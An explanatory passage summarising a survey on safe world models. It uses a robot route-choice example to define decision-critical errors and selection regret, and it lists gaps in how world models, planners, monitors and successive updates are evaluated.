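An overseer choosing among these tests and designs would want to know how errors in a world model lead to accidents. In *Towards Safe World Models*, an October 2026 survey citing 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that studies rarely follow the whole path from a prediction to its consequences.

They propose counting an error as *decision-critical* if it changes a safety-relevant decision, such as which plans are allowed, how the safest ones rank or which action the agent takes. At the fork, going north has a true collision risk of 10% and is worth 1, while going south is worth 3. If the robot's model puts the risk at 8%, north appears to be worth 6 − 0.08 × 50 = 2 and the robot still goes south. At 5%, north appears to be worth 3.5 and the robot goes north, into the crowd. But if the building's rules also ban any route with a risk above 9%,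 the 8% estimate is also a decision-critical error, because it makes a forbidden route look permissible.

Existing studies tend to measure one part of this path:

- Studies of models report how accurate the predictions are, but often not which prediction changed a plan.
- Studies of planners report rewards and costs without keeping the alternative futures that led to the choice.
- Tests of behaviour count collisions without recording what the world model represented at the time.
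- Studies of monitors report whether an alarm went off, but not whether it led to a successful intervention and recovery.

Wang and colleagues examined evaluation resources and found that none measured all of the following under one definition of a hazard: whether the internal state was valid, whether the model ranked alternative actions correctly, whether physical harm followed, whether an intervention came in time, and whether a faulty update could be reversed.

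To fill part of the gap, Wang and colleagues recommend giving the same set of candidate plans to the agent's world model and to an independent simulator. The *selection regret* is the simulator's value for the best plan minus its value for the plan the agent's model selected. If south is worth 3 in the simulator and north is worth 1, a robot that picks north has a regret of 2. They would also count how often the model classifies a dangerous plan as safe, and how often the planner fails to propose a known safe option. The last count is important because regret can be zero even when every candidate is bad, which might happen if the search never tries the service lift. They say the protocol still needs validation.

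They also call for a common record linking each observation to the internal state, the predictions, the ranking of plans, the action and the outcome. Such a record would make accidents much easier to investigate, but it couldn't establish mediation on its own. An overseer would also need the results of controlled interventions on the internal state, which the survey recommends separately.

Wang and colleagues describe the lack of testing across successive versions as the largest gap in how the field evaluates deployed systems. One update can change the latent states, the ranking of plans and the monitors' thresholds at once. A robot that followed every swapped plan before an update may have a new reflex that bypasses its plan afterwards, and the overseer won't know unless someone repeats the swaps.
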